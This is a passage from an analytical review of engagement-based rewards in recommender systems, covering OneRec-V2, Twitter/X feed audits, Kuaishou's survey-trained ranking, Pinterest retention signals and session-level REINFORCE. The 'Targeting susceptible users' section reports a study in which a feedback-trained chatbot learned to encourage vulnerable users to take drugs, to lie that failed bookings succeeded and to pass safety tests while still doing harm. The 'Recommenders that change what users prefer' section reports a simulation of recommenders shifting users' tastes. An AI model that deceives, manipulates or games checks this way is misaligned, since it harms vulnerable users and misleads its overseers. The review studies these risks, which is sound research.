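But the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. OneRec-V2 also has a new architecture and reads much longer viewing histories, which could strengthen its preference for familiar material. Sending it every request may also matter, because traditional pipelines often have separate rules for promoting new videos. The published results don't show whether the first OneRec also handled every request in the control group. The OneRec team reported that cold-start performance improved when the first OneRec served about a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic. A cleaner test would compare two versions of OneRec-V2,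 one trained with reinforcement learning and one without, each serving every request in its test group, and measure how many views new videos receive.

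## Whether engagement rewards track what users value

Even when a reward model predicts engagement correctly, engagement may be the wrong target. Someone may watch a video for a whole minute, as predicted, but would rather have seen something else. A more accurate reward model can make this problem worse, because it helps the policy find such videos. Correcting watch time for video length, or rewarding what people do after a click, gives a cleaner measure of engagement, but finding out whether people value what they engage with requires asking them.

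### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the team also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

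The figures below show how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author is hostile to reader's political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | not asked | −0.17 |

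Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so on political tweets it seems to have favored engagement over what people said they wanted. Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, so engagement was still a better guide to their preferences than recency. The audit didn't check Twitter's engagement predictions for individual tweets, so errors in those predictions could explain part of the political result.

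Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's stated preferences. The new timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because they dropped tweets from the other political side. They contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by stated preferences can therefore reinforce people's existing views, although a larger pool of tweets might have included more civil ones from the other side.

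A newer audit suggests that some kinds of engagement are worse guides to what users value than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared how 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that X's ranking promoted, the correlation was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

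People's likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41). Their replies barely did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the ranking algorithm learns from these arguments and then provokes more of them. They haven't tested this causally, and their engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, a reward that counts comments should distinguish friendly ones from hostile ones. For example, comments rose sharply under OneRec-V2's fused reward model, but that doesn't show whether the commenters were glad to have seen the videos.

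Neither audit tested an LLM-based recommender. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) comes closer, using language models to reorder real YouTube recommendations to fit a user's watch history. For users who had watched extremist or conspiratorial videos, two of the three models ranked such videos higher. This shows that a language model can amplify a harmful habit just by personalising well, but the study doesn't show what reinforcement learning on engagement would add.

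### Recommenders that change what users prefer

A policy can raise engagement by finding what a user likes, or by shifting the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this with a small conventional recommender in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Items and preferences are directions on a circle, and engagement is high when an item and a user's preference point the same way. The simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, which makes more engagement possible.

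One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise total engagement over a sequence of recommendations. The team scored each recommender's choices against the user's preferences at the time, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
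|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the resulting recommendations had no value when judged by the user's initial preferences. The penalised version maximised the sum of all three scores, so its lead on the two other than engagement is unsurprising. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as slight, although it left the penalised version below even the recommender that didn't plan ahead.

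Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward. It therefore shows how the incentive works but does not measure its strength on a real platform. They also tested whether a platform could detect the problem before deployment with a user model trained only on logged choices. This model estimated a combined score of 7.2 for a long-term recommender trained on its simulated users, when the true score was 3.4. It still ranked the penalised version higher, but it missed much of the harm.

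Deciding which preference changes count as harm is a harder problem. A strict penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences would also discourage recommendations that lead someone to love jazz. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should optimise when it can influence people's preferences. Each one either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

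### Targeting susceptible users

OneRec's version of GRPO scores each recommendation separately, which removes the incentive to plan a gradual change in users' tastes. But a policy can also learn to exploit people within a single interaction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rather than a recommender. They trained it on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations lasting one or two turns, using KTO, which learns from individual ratings and doesn't need preference pairs.

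In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when these made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

The fixes worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users falsely that a failed booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues removed conversations that a second language model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped doing this but began talking users out of booking.

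No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which bad advice could earn good ratings. A recommender that outputs only semantic IDs also has fewer ways to manipulate people, because it can't write to them, but it reads a detailed history that may reveal who is susceptible to gambling adverts or extreme diets. GRPO compares only rollouts for the same user, so other people's healthier reactions don't enter the comparison. An average over all users could easily hide harm to 2% of them.

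### The case for engagement

The main argument for ranking by engagement is that people return more often to feeds that use it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on largely chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. In 2020 experiments, such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

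This is good evidence against chronological feeds, but weaker evidence for using engagement as the only reward. The feeds that beat them also used measures of quality, such as penalties for clickbait. When Facebook removed many of those measures for a random group of users, activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Live tests of recommenders trained by reinforcement learning often last only a week, so the long-term effect could even be the opposite of the one measured.

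Few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be typical. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Participants still agreed that adding survey predictions to a ranking can improve retention. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend using surveys and measures of quality alongside engagement, which fits the evidence better than using either alone.

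### Rewards from surveys and requests

Kuaishou uses survey answers in training. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how it asks viewers, in a question below the video, whether they are satisfied with it. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers, compared with about 29,000 likes per million views on VK.

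If the same weights learned from both kinds of data, the behavioural data would overwhelm the survey data. EASQ therefore gives the survey its own small set of weights and blocks gradients so that neither task overwrites the other. A DPO loss then trains the main ranking model to prefer videos that people called satisfying. DPO normally uses a reference model to keep a policy close to its starting point. EASQ uses the survey network as the reference instead, so the loss pushes the main model hardest on pairs that the survey network already orders correctly. This may filter out some noisy answers, but it doesn't keep the main model close to its starting point.

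EASQ is a conventional ranking model. Kuaishou tested it for a week in two parts of its service.

| Metric | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Seven-day lifetime | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together with EASQ, so a platform doesn't always have to sacrifice one for the other. But EASQ also added new components to the ranking model, which could explain some of the gain in both. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who leave immediately never get to answer. Users are also asked about each video while it is playing, so their answers might miss later regret about the total time they spent watching, even if they were satisfied with every video.

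Another option is to let people say what they want in advance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, had a language model judge how well films matched written requests, then trained a faster model to imitate its judgements. The system combines the resulting ranking with one based on engagement scores from a conventional recommender. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and engagement didn't fall, though such a small study could easily have missed a modest drop. The judgements could also serve as a reward for an LLM-based recommender, but the recommender could then learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes.

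### Why retention is hard to use as a reward

Retention seems a better target than clicks because returning to an app is a deliberate choice, but a single recommendation has very little effect on it. Suppose a good recommendation raises the chance of a save from 2% to 3%, and the chance of the user returning the next day from 60% to 60.1%. A standard experiment would need about 3,800 users per group to detect the effect on saves, and about 3.8 million per group to detect the effect on returning.

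It is also difficult to work out which recommendations deserve credit for a user's return. If someone sees 200 items in a week and comes back the next week, all 200 preceded the same outcome. Rewarding them equally doesn't teach the model which ones helped, and a holiday or a friend's message may have mattered more than any of them. Assigning credit is harder still with GRPO, which compares several recommendations for the same user at the same moment. The user can experience only one of them, so a model has to predict the long-term effect of the others.

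Platforms therefore look for earlier signs that someone will return, as Netflix does with its long-term reward models. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for short-video search, combines retention with whether people had to reword their query, and sets the satisfaction reward to zero if they did.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain how Pinterest chooses such signs. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week and looked for behaviour that preceded an increase to at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. Only about 4% made that change. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted the increase. Skimming many topics seemed to predict it too, but the relationship reversed once the team accounted for how much each person had seen.

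Pinterest then added these signs to its conventional ranking models. Rewarding downloads and screenshots later in the session raised successful sessions by 0.36%, and the session rewards raised weekly active users by about 0.1%. A penalty for Pins that people opened for less than a second improved the overall figures for the home feed, but longer measurement showed falling retention among less active users. For them, even a half-second look often led to something useful. When the limit for this group was set at half a second, the trends in daily and weekly use were positive among all users.

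The average hid the harm to one group, which could happen with any long-term reward. Retention can't establish whether users value a service either, since people also return to apps they wish they used less.

### Session-level REINFORCE

Optimising for a whole session is a middle ground between optimising for a click and optimising for next month's retention. Matveev and colleagues' music recommender, which isn't a language model, takes this approach. Each track earns a reward of 1 if the user likes it, plus 0.1 times the fraction of the track they heard. Maximising the session's total reward takes later engagement into account, but it doesn't help if engagement is the wrong target. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, planning further ahead also gave the recommender a stronger incentive to change people's tastes.

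Matveev and colleagues cap the weight that their off-policy correction gives each logged track:

weight = min( 0.5, product of up to ten probability ratios )

The weight needs a cap because it is a product of ratios, and small differences compound. Ten ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58, and ten ratios of 0.7 multiply to about 0.03. The new policy starts as a copy of the model that estimates the old system's probabilities, so every ratio starts at 1 and every weight starts at the cap of 1. The correction therefore only reduces the influence of sequences that the new policy has become less likely to produce.

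The team estimated the reward per session in three ways:

- **Importance sampling** takes the logged rewards and reweights them by the probability ratios. It is unbiased if the old system's probabilities are known exactly, but very noisy.
- **The direct method** simulates sessions with a model that predicts likes and listening. It is steadier, but inherits that model's errors.
- **The doubly robust estimate** starts from the simulation and uses reweighted logged rewards to correct it. It is unbiased if either the old probabilities or the simulation's predictions are right.

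| Training | Importance sampling | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next track | 1.307 | 0.528 | 0.605 |
| Predict the next liked or finished track | 1.332 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| Session-level REINFORCE | 1.468 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

REINFORCE ranks first on all three estimates, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Real sessions in the test data earned 0.586. A model that imitates the log should earn about the same, but importance sampling estimates more than twice that. REINFORCE beats training on liked or finished tracks by 2% on the doubly robust estimate but by only 0.2% on the direct method. Most of the 2% lead therefore depends on reweighting, the less reliable part of the estimate, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

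The off-policy correction mattered more than the longer horizon. Without the correction, REINFORCE's doubly robust estimate was 0.613, lower than the estimate for simply training on liked or finished tracks. Correcting with one ratio per weight raised the estimate to 0.625, and using ten raised it to 0.631. Raising the cap from 0.5 to 10 left the doubly robust estimate unchanged but lowered the importance-sampling estimate by 21%.

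Simulated sessions can also help choose tracks at serving time. The recommender simulates several eight-track continuations, selects the one with the highest predicted reward and plays its first track. This raised the direct-method estimate for all three models, and the model trained on liked or finished tracks scored slightly higher than REINFORCE. But both the selection and the evaluation relied on the same feedback model, so only a live test could show whether listeners would like the sessions more.
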